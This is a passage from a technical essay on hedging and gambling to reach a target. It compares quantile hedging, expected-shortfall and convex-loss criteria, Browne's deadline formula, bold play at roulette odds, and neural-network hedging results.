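When p is greater than 1, the loss function is strictly convex, so each extra unit of shortfall adds more to the loss than the one before. This gives the hedger a reason to reduce large shortfalls before small ones. Economists call the expected value of such a loss a lower partial moment, and Föllmer and Leukert point out that minimising it is equivalent to maximising expected utility. The utility function is state-dependent, rises ever more slowly as the payment approaches the claim, and is flat beyond it.

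The best payoff follows from comparing the value of small payments. Let s be the shortfall in some state and l′(s) the slope of the loss function there, which is the harm done by the last unit of shortfall. Spending a little more on that state reduces the average loss by l′(s)·dP/dP* per unit of budget. If this figure differed between two partly paid states, the hedger could do better by moving money from the lower to the higher. At the best payoff it therefore has the same value, c, in every partly paid state. In some states even the first unit of payment is worth less than c, and there the hedger pays nothing. The shortfall in each state is thus

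the smaller of I(c·dP*/dP) and H,

where I is the inverse of l′ and c is the value that uses up the budget.

We can check this in the four-state market with the quadratic loss l(x) = x²/2, whose slope l′(s) is the shortfall s. With a budget of 10, the best payoffs are 0, 0, 10 and 80, which leave shortfalls of 10, 20, 40 and 20. An extra unit of budget would reduce the average loss by 40 × 0.25/0.2 = 50 in state 3, and by 20 × 0.25/0.1 = 50 in state 4. It would reduce the average loss by only 6.25 in state 1 and 16.7 in state 2, so the hedger pays nothing towards the debts in those states.

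The linear hedger's payoff of 0, 0, 0 and 100 is not optimal under the quadratic loss. The last few units paid in state 4 remove only a very small shortfall, which hardly counts once squared, while the creditor is still 50 short in state 3. Moving 2 units of budget from state 4 to state 3 lowers the payment in state 4 by 20 and raises the payment in state 3 by 10. The average squared shortfall falls from 750 to 625, although the expected shortfall rises from 20 to 22.5.

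When p exceeds 1, the hedger falls short of the target in every state where it owes something. The slope of the loss function x^p is zero at x = 0, so a very small shortfall adds almost nothing to the expected loss. The hedger can reduce the expected loss by accepting that shortfall and moving the money to a state with a larger one. The success probability therefore drops to the probability that nothing is due.

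This drop can be much larger than the change in the payoff. With p = 1.1 and a budget of 10 in the four-state market, the best hedge pays about 99.95 in state 4 and 0.02 in state 3. These payments are very close to those of the linear hedge, but the success probability falls from 0.25 to zero. Favero and Vargiolu prove that in their market the best payoffs under strictly convex losses approach a linear-loss payoff as the loss functions approach the linear one. A hedger in that market who is slightly unsure of the right loss function will thus choose nearly the right payments, although the success probability may differ considerably from that of the right hedge.

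The result that the optimal hedge misses every target depends on Föllmer and Leukert's assumption that the loss function has zero slope at zero, and convexity alone is not enough. The loss x + x²/200, for example, is strictly convex but has a slope of 1 at zero. In the four-state market with a budget of 10, the best hedge under this loss still pays 100 in state 4 and nothing elsewhere, because state 4 offers twice as much value for money as state 3, while a shortfall of 50 raises the slope of the loss only from 1 to 1.5. Convexity changes the hedge only if it is strong enough to outweigh the differences in price between states.

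### Extreme caution

As p increases without limit, large shortfalls increasingly dominate the average. Föllmer and Leukert prove that the best payoff approaches (H − c)+, with c chosen to fit the budget. The hedger pays the claim minus c, or nothing if the claim is smaller than c. If the claim is a call, the payoff is a call with a higher strike.

The deduction is the smallest limit on the shortfall that the budget can guarantee. Keeping the shortfall within a lower limit b in every state would require a payoff of at least (H − b)+, which costs more than the hedger has. In the three-month example the new strike is about 119, so the creditor never loses more than 9. This cap raises the expected shortfall only slightly, from the minimum of 1.78 to 1.81.

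The real-world probabilities have no effect on this payoff. The hedger finds c from market prices alone, so an error in the estimated drift cannot lead to the wrong hedge. Such an error can mislead the linear hedger, who decides which states to cover by comparing real-world probabilities with prices. Poor estimates of P are therefore a reason to choose a high exponent, even for someone who does not otherwise fear large losses.

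### The four hedges compared

The table shows the best hedge in the four-state market under each criterion, with a budget of 10 and claims of 10, 20, 50 and 100.

| Loss function | Payoffs in states 1 to 4 | Success probability | Expected shortfall | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail (p falling to 0) | 10, 20, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Linear (p = 1) | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.25 | 20 | 50 |
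| Quadratic (p = 2) | 0, 0, 10, 80 | 0 | 22.5 | 40 |
| p rising without limit | 0, 0, 16.7, 66.7 | 0 | 24.2 | 33.3 |

Replacing the pass/fail score with a linear loss nearly halves the expected shortfall and halves the worst one. It also changes which states the hedger leaves unpaid, but the hedger still pays the claim in full in some states and nothing in the rest. Partial payments appear only with a convex loss, because only then does a second unit of shortfall in one state do more harm than a first unit in another equally likely state.

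An agent that cares about the size of its failures can therefore still choose an all-or-nothing payoff. The linear hedger counts every unit of shortfall, but would give up one state entirely for a slightly better price in another. Preventing this requires a loss function that penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally, not just one that gives partial credit for partial payment.

The convex hedges, however, pay nothing in states 1 and 2 and never settle a debt in full. For a creditor who needs the whole sum, the quadratic hedge fails in all four states, while the quantile hedge fails in only two.

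### Trading and computing the hedge

Convexity also makes a hedge easier to carry out when prices move continuously. The payoff of the linear hedge of the three-month call jumps from 0 to 19.5 as the final share price crosses 129.5, so if the price is near 129.5 at the deadline, the hedger faces the same difficulty as a quantile hedger near a cutoff. For any p above 1 the payoff has no jumps, and Föllmer and Leukert note that this avoids the difficulty of hedging knock-out options. By p = 5 the payoff already looks much like that of a call with a higher strike.

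The jumps also cause trouble for machine learning. In *Deep Partial Hedging*, Hou, Krabichler and Wunsch (2021) trained small neural networks to hedge a call by minimising the average of x^p/p in simulated markets. They gave the networks the starting capital and the claim, but not Föllmer and Leukert's formulas. For exponents above 1, the networks learned payoffs close to the theoretical ones. For comparison, they also used the standard method, which aimed to replicate the theoretical payoff by adjusting the holdings at 100 dates.

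| Average loss | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, free trading | 18.14 | 16.75 | 14.31 |
| Standard method, free trading | 19.64 | 36.69 | 32.63 |
| Network, 1% transaction costs | 18.09 | 16.39 | 15.58 |
| Standard method, 1% transaction costs | 26.45 | 44.01 | 37.84 |

Figures are comparable only within a column, because the loss is on a different scale for each exponent. The networks did better in every column, and their advantage was larger when trading was costly. The comparison is imperfect because both methods could let the value of the holdings fall below zero. Two of the networks' losses were slightly lower with transaction costs than without, so small differences probably mean little.

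For exponents between zero and one, Hou and colleagues had difficulty getting the networks to find the jumps in the payoff, and they found no simple remedy. They inconsistently list the linear case both among the exponents that cause difficulty and among those that work. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep Partial Hedging* (2022), adds that the method works only above a certain level of risk aversion.

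## A fixed target: where the two criteria choose the same bet

In the four-state market, the hedger who maximised the probability of success covered different states from the one who minimised the expected shortfall, because the debt varied from 10 to 100. Many targets are fixed, such as the 100 a saver needs for a deposit whether share prices rise or fall. In a complete market with a floor of zero, the two aims lead to the same bet when the target is a single number K.

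### Why the bets coincide

The quantile hedger's condition, dP/dP* > ã·H, differs from the linear hedger's only by the factor H. If H equals K everywhere, both hedgers cover the states where dP/dP* is above some constant. Covering a set of states A then costs K·P*(A), so both hedgers have the same constant for a given budget.

An all-or-nothing payoff leaves a shortfall of K whenever it fails. Its expected shortfall is therefore K times its probability of failure, and lowering one lowers the other.

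The three gambles in the first section also had a fixed target of 100, yet A had the best success probability and B the lowest expected shortfall. The rankings differed because the agent had to take one of the three gambles as it stood. In a complete market whose prices matched the real probabilities, an agent with B's sure 90 could exchange it for a payoff of 100 with probability 0.9. The expected shortfall would still be 10, but the success probability would rise from zero to 0.9. If some states were cheap relative to their real probability, the agent could improve both figures.

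Gambling thus gives wealth below the target a value even under a pass/fail score. At fair prices, wealth of 90 can buy a 0.9 chance of success, and wealth of 50 a 0.5 chance. On a graph of score against wealth, these values form a straight line from zero at no wealth to one at K. This line is called the concave envelope of the pass/fail step. An agent who minimises expected shortfall already scores wealth along it.

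The states must also be small enough that the debtor can use up his budget by fully covering them in order, starting with the highest ratio of real probability to price. Suppose he owed 100 apples in either kind of weather, the interest rate were zero and he had 70 apples to spend. Good weather has a real probability of 0.4, and each apple delivered in it costs 0.3 apples today. Bad weather has a real probability of 0.6 and a price of 0.7. To maximise his chance of success, he would cover bad weather, which uses the whole budget and leaves an expected shortfall of 40 apples. To minimise the expected shortfall, he would cover good weather first and spend the remaining 40 apples on bad weather. This would reduce his expected shortfall to 25.7 apples, but it would also reduce his probability of success from 0.6 to 0.4. The difference disappears when prices vary continuously.

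In *Hedging goals*, Krabichler and Wunsch (2023) state as a corollary that, for a constant claim H, the best policies for quantile hedging and efficient hedging coincide, where efficient hedging means minimising the expected shortfall. They prove this for every loss x^p with p between zero and one. The cutoff in their proof is a constant times H^(1 − p), and the budget makes that constant proportional to H^(p − 1), so H cancels. Föllmer and Leukert also used the term "efficient hedging" for convex losses, and the result fails for strictly convex ones such as the quadratic loss.

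### Browne's formula

*Reaching goals by a deadline* (Browne, 1999) shows how an investor who trades continuously in the Black-Scholes model can maximise the probability of reaching K by time T. The investor should replicate a digital option, which here pays K if the share ends above a cutoff price and nothing otherwise. The investor chooses the cutoff so that the option costs exactly V₀. With several shares, the option depends on the value of the growth-optimal portfolio, the mix of shares and cash that grows fastest in the long run.

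The success probability follows in a few steps. Let θ be the share's excess return per unit of risk, which is its expected return above the interest rate divided by its volatility, and suppose θ is positive. Let Φ(d) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below d, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ. With a zero interest rate, the pricing probability that the share ends above the cutoff can be written Φ(d), where a lower cutoff means a higher d. The option then costs K·Φ(d), and setting this equal to V₀ gives d = Φ⁻¹(V₀/K). Under the real probabilities the share also drifts upwards, by θ√T standard deviations over the whole period. The chance of success is therefore

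Φ(Φ⁻¹(V₀/K) + θ√T).

Suppose an agent has 50, needs 100, and has one year to get there. The share costs 100 today and has a volatility of 20% and a drift of 8%, so θ√T is 0.4. Because 50 is half of the target, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and the agent succeeds with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655. The option pays if the share ends above about 98. In the other 34.5% of cases the agent loses everything, so the expected shortfall is 34.5.

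The table compares this with the best policies under convex losses.

| Loss exponent p | Final wealth | Success probability | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1, including pass/fail | 100 if the share ends above 98, otherwise 0 | 0.655 | 34.5 |
| 2 | Rises smoothly with the share price; between 23 and 79 in nine cases out of ten | 0 | 42.9 |
| Rising without limit | 50 in every case | 0 | 50 |

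The quadratic agent never reaches its target, like the quadratic hedger in the four-state market, but it loses everything in only about 1% of cases. As p rises without limit, the best policy is to keep the 50 in cash, which Krabichler and Wunsch call total risk aversion.

Krabichler and Wunsch also work out a ten-year example with a target of 100, a starting sum of 70 and a 1% interest rate, at which cash alone would grow to 77. Under the linear loss, the agent succeeds with probability 0.93 and otherwise ends with nothing. With p = 1.5 the success probability is zero, but the agent ends with at least 50 in 95% of cases, and with p = 5 it ends with at least 74. The average result falls from 93 to 89 and then to 80.

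The cutoff price does not depend on the drift, so an agent who knows only that the share's expected return is above the interest rate can still find the best policy. This is useful because drift is hard to estimate. For the three-month call, by contrast, the estimated drift affected which prices the linear hedger covered. The agent does need the drift to calculate its probability of success, which would be 0.58 if the true θ√T were 0.2. If the true θ√T were −0.4, the agent would have bet in the wrong direction, and the probability would be only 0.345.

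### An agent without a target

An agent who maximises the expected result has no best policy in this market, even with a floor of zero. It can get a higher expected result than the digital option gives by raising the cutoff price, which makes the option much cheaper, so the same 50 buys a far larger payoff.

| Share must end above | Wealth if it does | Real probability | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
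| 98 | 100 | 0.655 | 65.5 |
| 146 | 2,200 | 0.055 | 120 |
| 179 | 37,000 | 0.0047 | 173 |
| 218 | 1.58 million | 0.00016 | 251 |

Each time the cutoff rises, the price of the option falls by a larger factor than the real probability of a payout. The expected result therefore grows without limit, while the chance of ending with anything shrinks towards zero. Our debtor had a best choice under this aim because he could bet on only two kinds of weather. Here there is no best choice, because a higher cutoff always gives a higher expected result.

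A target removes this incentive. An agent that values money only up to 100 gains nothing from holding 2,200 in some states, so it spends its 50 on a payoff of 100 in the set of states with the highest total real probability it can afford. This cap alone explains the difference between a 65.5% chance of 100 and a near-certain loss of everything.

### How the stake grows near the deadline

Replicating the digital option means adjusting the amount held in the share as time passes. Let x be current wealth and τ the time left. The option is worth x = K·Φ(d), where d is now

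(log(X/c) − σ²τ/2)/(σ√τ),

for a current share price X and a cutoff c. A small proportional rise in the share price increases d by that proportion divided by σ√τ, and each unit of d adds K·φ(d) to the option's value, where φ is the normal density, the slope of Φ. To gain the same amount from the shares, the agent must hold K·φ(d)/(σ√τ) of them by value. Since d = Φ⁻¹(x/K), the amount in the risky asset is

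K·φ(Φ⁻¹(x/K))/(σ√τ).

With a target of 100 and a volatility of 20%, this gives the following holdings.

| Current wealth | One year left | One month left | One trading day left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 90 | 88 | 304 | 1,390 |
| 25 or 75 | 159 | 550 | 2,520 |
| 50 | 200 | 690 | 3,170 |
| 99 | 13 | 46 | 210 |

An agent with wealth of 50 and a year left borrows 150 and holds 200 in shares. With the same wealth and one trading day left, it borrows more than 3,100, and a 1.6% fall in the share price would ruin it. The holding grows because the share has less time to move. When wealth is 50, the holding multiplied by the share's standard deviation over the remaining time is always about 40, so the agent takes the same total risk in both cases.

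The stake is the same size at equal distances above and below 50, but it is much larger relative to wealth when the agent is below 50. With a year left, an agent with 90 invests slightly less than its wealth, while an agent with 10 invests nearly nine times its wealth.

Even with only one day left, such a gamble gives an agent with 50 a 0.51 probability of success, compared with 0.655 when it had a whole year. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) points out that the stake grows fast enough to keep the chance of success above zero as time runs out. The chance approaches x/K, the probability of winning a single fair bet for the missing amount.

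Stakes of this size are uncommon in the 50-to-100 example because, by the last day, the share is usually well above or well below the cutoff and the agent's wealth is already close to 100 or zero. The agent starts the last day with between 10 and 90 in only about 6% of cases.

An agent who minimises the expected shortfall holds exactly the same amounts at every moment as one with the pass/fail score, so this behaviour doesn't depend on getting no credit for 99. The shortfall agent gets partial credit for a near miss and still borrows 3,100 on the last day. Its score rises in a straight line up to the target, so a fair gamble below the target leaves its expected score unchanged, and the share's positive drift makes the gamble slightly better than fair. With a quadratic loss, the stake hardly grows. In the same market, an agent with that loss and wealth of 50 holds about 94 in shares with a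 year left and about 100 with a day left.

### What limits on trading change

Few agents could carry out Browne's policy to the end. Krabichler and Wunsch note that it requires an unlimited credit line with too little collateral, and that an investor who trades only at intervals can lose far more than the starting sum. The investor could buy a digital option from a bank instead, but would then depend on the bank's solvency. Krabichler and Wunsch also reject the policy for pension funds because retirement savings "are not supposed to be a Bernoulli experiment", meaning a single random trial that either succeeds or fails.

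Near the deadline, a limit on borrowing lowers the agent's chance of reaching the target. Suppose the agent may hold shares worth at most five times its wealth. With one trading day left, a typical movement in the share price would then change its wealth by about 6%. Going from 50 to 100 would take a movement eleven times as large, so an agent with 50 has practically no chance, compared with 0.51 under Browne's policy. An agent with 94 would still have a reasonable chance. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* observes that under any finite cap on leverage, the chance of success falls to zero at the deadline for an agent still below the target.

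With plenty of time left, a cap on the bet may barely lower the chance of success. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, check their numerical method against Browne's formula and find that the success probabilities under caps of 2, 5 and 10 times wealth approach the formula's value as the cap rises. They then study a household that saves for retirement but must also pay about $29,800 if a job loss occurs at a random time. When the household is just short of that sum, it does best to hold five times its wealth in shares, the most the model allows, and to cut the holding sharply at a wealth of about $29,650. Campbell and colleagues describe the cap of five as a modelling choice, so in this range the size of the bet depends on an assumption about what lenders permit.

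Limits on trading can also separate the two criteria. The equivalence depended on the agent's ability to turn any wealth below the target into a fair gamble between zero and K. *Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (Qian and Yang, 2023) reviews work on when that is possible. If a rule limits only purchases or only short sales, the agent can still take unlimited risk in the other direction, and the pass/fail score remains equivalent to its concave envelope. Limits on both break the equivalence. An agent who maximises the probability of success may then sell short a share that it expects to rise, because it needs a large movement and cares little about the direction. An agent who minimises the expected shortfall would never do this, because extra risk cannot raise average wealth, counted only up to the target, and betting against a share expected to rise lowers it.

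Transaction costs are a softer limit. If buying shares costs 0.1%, an agent with 50 could buy 50,000 worth before the costs used up its wealth, but much smaller trades are already expensive. Buying 3,170 worth of shares and selling them again costs about 6, an eighth of the agent's wealth. In Qian and Yang's examples, which cover the last few weeks before the deadline, the agent often builds a larger position than Browne's policy would hold at the time, because it can't rely on building an even larger one at the last moment. It trades less when it is very close to the target or to ruin. It may also keep a large short position, even if the share has a positive expected return, to avoid the cost of switching.

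Costs and infrequent trading affect the success probability much more than the expected shortfall. Krabichler and Wunsch tested this in their ten-year example by using reinforcement learning to train small networks on 10,000 simulated share-price paths. The networks chose a holding each week, starting with 70 and aiming for 100. For comparison, Krabichler and Wunsch applied the theoretical policy at the same weekly dates. The table gives their results for the linear loss.

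| Method | Success probability | Expected success ratio | Wealth exceeded in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, continuous trading | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Theoretical policy, weekly | 0.47 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Network, weekly | 0.41 | 0.89 | 49 |
| Theoretical policy, weekly, 0.5% costs | 0.01 | 0.88 | −3 |
| Network, weekly, 0.5% costs | 0.36 | 0.88 | 49 |

Trading weekly instead of continuously halves the success probability of the theoretical policy but barely changes the success ratio. The hedge still tends to finish near 100, but small errors put it just below the target about as often as just above. Trading costs push nearly all of these results slightly below 100. These small misses would barely affect the average shortfall, but an agent judged strictly on reaching 100 would do better to aim a little higher.

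The networks did not minimise the expected shortfall exactly. Training often got stuck on holding a constant number of shares, so Krabichler and Wunsch smoothed the loss and added a small penalty for finishing above 100. The last layer of each network also kept the holding between zero and one share, which ruled out the enormous positions that the digital option can require near the end. That limit may explain why the networks ended with at least 49 in 95% of cases, while the theoretical policy with costs could leave the agent in debt.

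## How odds and deadlines make the best play bold or cautious

Browne's investor had favourable odds and a deadline, and borrowed more and more as time ran out. We can separate the effects of odds and deadlines with a simpler game. A gambler has 50 and wants 100. She bets at even money, so she wins or loses what she stakes. She cannot borrow, and she stops when she has 100 or nothing.

On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so a bet on red wins with probability about 0.474. The table shows her chance of reaching 100 if she always stakes the same amount, first at these odds and then with the odds reversed in her favour.

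| Stake on each bet | Average number of bets | Success at 18/38 | Success at 20/38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.448 | 0.552 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.371 | 0.629 |
| 5 | 92 | 0.259 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 940 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Siegrist derives the formulas behind these figures in *How to Gamble If You Must*. A gambler who starts with x and bets one unit at a time reaches the target a with probability ((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1), where p is the probability of winning each bet, p ≠ 1/2, and q = 1 − p.

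The reason for the pattern is the total amount she stakes. At roulette odds, each unit staked loses 1/19 of a unit on average. Since she ends with either 100 or nothing, her average final wealth is 100 times her chance of success, so

100 × success probability = 50 − (average total staked)/19.

The gambler loses 2.6 on average if she makes a single bet of 50. If she bets one unit at a time, she stakes an average of 940 in total and loses an average of 49.5, nearly everything she has. When the odds are reversed, she gains on average instead, and staking more in total improves her chance of reaching the target.

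### Bold play at bad odds

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory of such games in a 1965 book. In the strategy they called bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, states their main result that bold play maximises the probability of eventually reaching the target if each bet wins with a probability below one half.

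Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online text on probability, gives a proof. Let F(x) be the chance that a gambler with a fraction x of the target reaches it under bold play. If x is at most one half, she stakes everything and must win to continue, so F(x) = p·F(2x). If x is more than one half, she either reaches the target at once or drops to 2x − 1, so F(x) = p + q·F(2x − 1).

Suppose she stakes some other amount y once, then returns to bold play. Her chance becomes p·F(x + y) + q·F(x − y). If this is never more than F(x), a single departure from bold play cannot help, and neither can a series of them, because each one leaves F the same or lower on average.

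The proof checks the inequality first for fortunes of 0 and 1, then for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. At each stage, the two formulas for F reduce the inequality to one from an earlier stage, sometimes with an extra term proportional to q − p. That term has the right sign only if the odds are not in the gambler's favour. A gambler with 50 who stakes 25 and then plays boldly succeeds with probability 0.461, compared with 0.474 if she stakes all 50.

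Dubins showed that bold play is not the only optimal strategy. Suppose a gambler has 30 and wants to reach 100. Under bold play she stakes all 30, and if she wins, she stakes 40 of her 60. She has the same chance of reaching 100 if she starts by staking 20. If she wins that bet, she stakes all 50, and if she loses it, she stakes her last 10.

Either way, she reaches 100 by winning twice, or gets to 20 after one win and one loss and carries on from there. Her chance of success is 0.27 under both plans, because the order of the win and the loss doesn't affect the probabilities. Siegrist describes an infinite family of such strategies, in which the gambler plays boldly for a nearer goal first. Some involve many more bets than bold play, but in all of them a gambler with exactly 50 stakes everything.

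Bold play can begin with a small stake. Dubins and Savage extended their theorem to bets at other unfavourable odds. A roulette bet on a single number wins with probability 1/38 and pays 35 times the stake, so a gambler with 50 can reach 100 with one win by staking 1.43. After each loss, she raises her stake just enough that a win would still take her to 100. She reaches 100 with probability 0.481, which is higher than with one bet of 50 on red, because on average she stakes less in total.

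A limit on stakes can make bold play suboptimal. Suppose the casino caps bets at 30 and a gambler with 49 wants to reach 100. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins in a row take her to 38, 68 and 98, so she needs a fourth. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are very rare, needing one fewer win matters more than staking the extra unit. Schweinsberg proves that whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, a slightly smaller bet does better from some fortune, however small the house's advantage. If the limit is exactly a third, a quarter or a fifth of the target, and so on, staking as much as the limit allows remains optimal.

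Bold play can also be suboptimal if the win probability depends on the gambler's fortune, even if that probability is always below one half. For example, a gambler who faced unusually bad odds whenever she held exactly 50 would try to avoid that amount.

### Cautious play at good odds

When the odds favour the gambler and she has unlimited time, she should make the smallest bets the house accepts. Siegrist proves this for stakes in whole units and any win probability of at least one half. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, shows that it also holds when the win probability varies with her fortune, as long as it never drops below one half.

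At exactly even odds, the size of the bets doesn't affect the chance of reaching the target. A gambler who starts with 50 and plays until she has 100 or nothing reaches 100 half the time, whether she makes one bet or thousands.

If the house has no minimum bet, a gambler with favourable odds has no best strategy, because she can always improve her chances by making smaller bets. If she wins each bet with probability 20/38, halving her bets from one unit raises her chance of reaching the target from 0.995 to 0.99997. A high minimum bet lowers her chances. If the house accepts only multiples of 25, her best chance with the same odds and target is 0.552.

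Moderately larger bets can reach a target much faster than small ones. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.6 and wants to turn 100 into 200. Staking all 100 on one bet gives her a 0.6 probability of success. One-unit bets almost never fail, but take 500 rounds on average. If she stakes about a tenth of her current fortune each round, she succeeds with probability 0.9999 in an average of 45 rounds.

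### Adding a deadline

Martin Kulldorff, whose work inspired quantile hedging, studied favourable games with a deadline in *Optimal Control of Favorable Games with a Time Limit* (1993). He and David Heath found the best strategy for a single favourable investment, and Browne's *Reaching goals by a deadline* (1999) extended their results to several shares.

The reasoning behind the quantile hedge also gives the best strategy for even-money bets. Suppose the gambler can stake any fraction of a unit and has n bets left. Each of the 2^n possible sequences of wins and losses accounts for an equal share of the cost of guaranteeing 100, so with 50 she can afford to succeed in half of them. If the odds favour her, the most likely sequences are those with the most wins. So when n is odd, she should arrange her stakes to reach 100 if and only if she wins more bets than she loses.

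With three bets left, she stakes 25. If she wins, she has 75 and stakes 25 again; if she loses, she stakes her remaining 25. If she wins one of the first two bets and loses the other, she has 50 and stakes all of it on the third. The table gives the first stake and the chance of success for longer deadlines, at a win probability of 20/38.

| Bets left | First stake | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
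| 1 | 50 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.539 |
| 11 | 12.3 | 0.571 |
| 101 | 4.0 | 0.702 |
| 1,001 | 1.3 | 0.952 |

As in Browne's market, the best stake grows as the deadline approaches. With 101 bets left, one-unit stakes would be hopeless, because the gambler would have to win about three quarters of the bets to gain 50 units.

A deadline is also much more restrictive than an average playing time of the same length. In Ekhad and Zeilberger's example, a strict limit of 45 rounds would reduce the chance of success to at most about 0.91, even with the best stakes.

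When the odds are unfavourable, a deadline does not change the best first bet for a gambler with 50, because bold play ends after one bet. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* similarly shows that bold play remains optimal in continuous-time versions of this game and of roulette when playing time is limited.

### Solving a small game backwards

Ekhad and Zeilberger imagine a gambler who must repay a loan shark by a deadline or be killed, which makes a pass/fail score reasonable. They find the best stake by dynamic programming, a method that starts with the last bet and works backwards. Let f(i, T) be her best chance of success with i units and T bets left. For each possible stake x, she works out

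p·f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p)·f(i − x, T − 1),

and chooses the stake that gives the highest value.

Suppose a gambler has 2 units, needs at least 6, and can make four even-money bets, each of which she wins with probability 0.4. She can stake any whole number of units up to what she has. With one bet left, her chance of reaching the target is 0 if she has fewer than 3 units, 0.4 if she has 3 to 5, and 1 if she has 6 or more. We can use these chances to find her best stakes with two bets left, and then use the resulting chances to find her best stakes with three.

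| Units held | One bet left | Two bets left | Three bets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.496 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the first of the four bets, she compares three stakes. If she stakes nothing, she still has 2 units with three bets left, and her chance of reaching the target is 0.16. A stake of 1 takes her to 3 units or 1, so her chance is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.1984. A stake of 2 takes her to 4 units or none, so her chance is 0.4 × 0.496 = 0.1984.

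The tie is another case where bold play has an equally good alternative. If she stakes 1, she plays for half the target first, like the gambler who staked 20 of her 30. Without a deadline her best chance would be 0.211, so the limit of four bets lowers her chance only slightly.

If she won each bet with probability 0.6 instead, stakes of 1 and 2 would still give the same probability of success, 0.4464. With no limit on the number of bets, she could succeed with probability 0.609 by staking 1 each time, but she has only four bets. Bold play is therefore optimal here despite the favourable odds.

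### When the two criteria disagree

The bets that maximise the probability of success can increase the expected shortfall. The table compares both figures for a gambler with 50 and no deadline.

| Play | Success at 18/38 | Expected shortfall at 18/38 | Success at 20/38 | Expected shortfall at 20/38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One bet of 50 | 0.474 | 52.6 | 0.526 | 47.4 |
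| One-unit bets to the end | 0.005 | 99.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

At roulette odds, an agent who minimises the expected shortfall does not play, because each unit staked adds 1/19 to that shortfall. An agent who maximises the probability of success stakes all 50, because keeping it guarantees failure. Staking it gives the second agent a 47% chance of success but raises its expected shortfall by 2.6, which is a sensible trade if 50 is of no use to it.

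In a complete market with a fixed target, the two agents chose the same bet, because half the target could always buy at least a 50% chance of reaching it. The roulette player cannot take the casino's side of the bet, so her best chance with half the target is below 50%. When the odds are in her favour, the two criteria agree again. Even with a deadline, an agent who minimised the expected shortfall would choose the stakes in the table for 1 to 1,001 bets.

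An agent who maximises the expected result also refuses to play roulette, but at favourable odds it stakes its whole fortune on every bet, because it gains on average from each unit staked and has no target to stop at. After ten bets, each won with probability 20/38, its average wealth has grown from 50 to 84, but the probability that it has lost everything is 0.998. Over the same ten bets, an agent that only wants to reach 100 first stakes about 12.

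Whether a pass/fail score makes an agent bold therefore depends on the environment. It does when the available bets are unfavourable and the agent has no other way to reach the target, or when a deadline or a high minimum stake stops it from spreading favourable bets over many rounds. More time makes the agent more cautious only if the odds are in its favour. At roulette odds, an agent with 50 will stake it all however long it has.

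## What a zero payoff on failure does, and what a lower floor does

The roulette player staked everything because the odds were against her, but critics object to the pass/fail score even when the odds are good. They say it leads to all-or-nothing results, scores a near miss the same as a disaster, and puts failures where they do the most harm. An agent who minimises the expected shortfall avoids only some of these objections.

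### Three objections to the pass/fail score

An agent who minimises the expected shortfall also ends up with an all-or-nothing result, whether or not the target is fixed. Only a loss function that penalises large shortfalls more than in proportion to their size avoids this result.

The pass/fail score by definition counts a near miss the same as a disaster, while expected shortfall does not. As we saw, this difference doesn't affect behaviour in a complete market with a fixed target, but it matters when the agent has fewer choices.

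Krabichler and Wunsch give an example, restated here in round numbers. An investor has 100 and needs 100 at the end of the year. A bank account would shrink her money to 99, while shares in a start-up would multiply it by either 2.72 or 0.37. She can reach 100 only if she buys some shares. Putting 0.58 into shares and the rest in the bank gets her to 100 if the start-up does well and leaves her with 98.6 if it does badly. Staking all 100 gives her the same chance of success, and so the same pass/fail score, but leaves her with 37 if the start-up does badly.

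Krabichler and Wunsch conclude that the criterion may be too rigid, since buying the shares at all would be inadvisable in practice. An investor who minimised the expected shortfall would stake 0.58 if the start-up's chance of doing well was above about 26%, and nothing otherwise. The pass/fail investor could also settle on 0.58 by using expected shortfall to break ties. Even then, she would accept a much larger shortfall for a slightly better chance of success.

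The objection about where failures occur applies only when the target varies. The quantile hedge of a call leaves the highest share prices uncovered, where the hedger owes the most. Minimising the expected shortfall removes the hedger's reason to leave large debts uncovered, but does not give them priority. If the share has a positive drift, a hedger who minimises expected shortfall leaves the low share prices uncovered instead.

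An insurer who owes the most after a crash would therefore leave its largest debts unpaid under either criterion. *On the shortfall risk control* mentions a claim that pays one divided by the share price, for which the linear hedger's shortfall has no upper limit. This objection does not apply when the target is a fixed number, because every failure then leaves the same amount unpaid.

### Letting the agent run up a debt

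The floor of zero is separate from the pass/fail score. In the 50-to-100 example, it limits the agent's loss to 50. We can see its effect by keeping the score but letting the agent owe up to m.

The agent has 50 and needs 100. It can raise the other 50 today by selling a contract that requires it to pay 100 + m if the share ends below some cutoff price. If it keeps the full 100 in cash, it ends with 100 if the share ends above the cutoff, and with a debt of m otherwise. A larger m allows a lower cutoff, because a buyer will pay the same 50 for a smaller chance of a larger sum.

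Adding m to every amount turns this into the original problem, with a starting sum of 50 + m, a target of 100 + m and a floor of zero. The contract is therefore the best policy for that debt limit, and Browne's formula gives a success probability of

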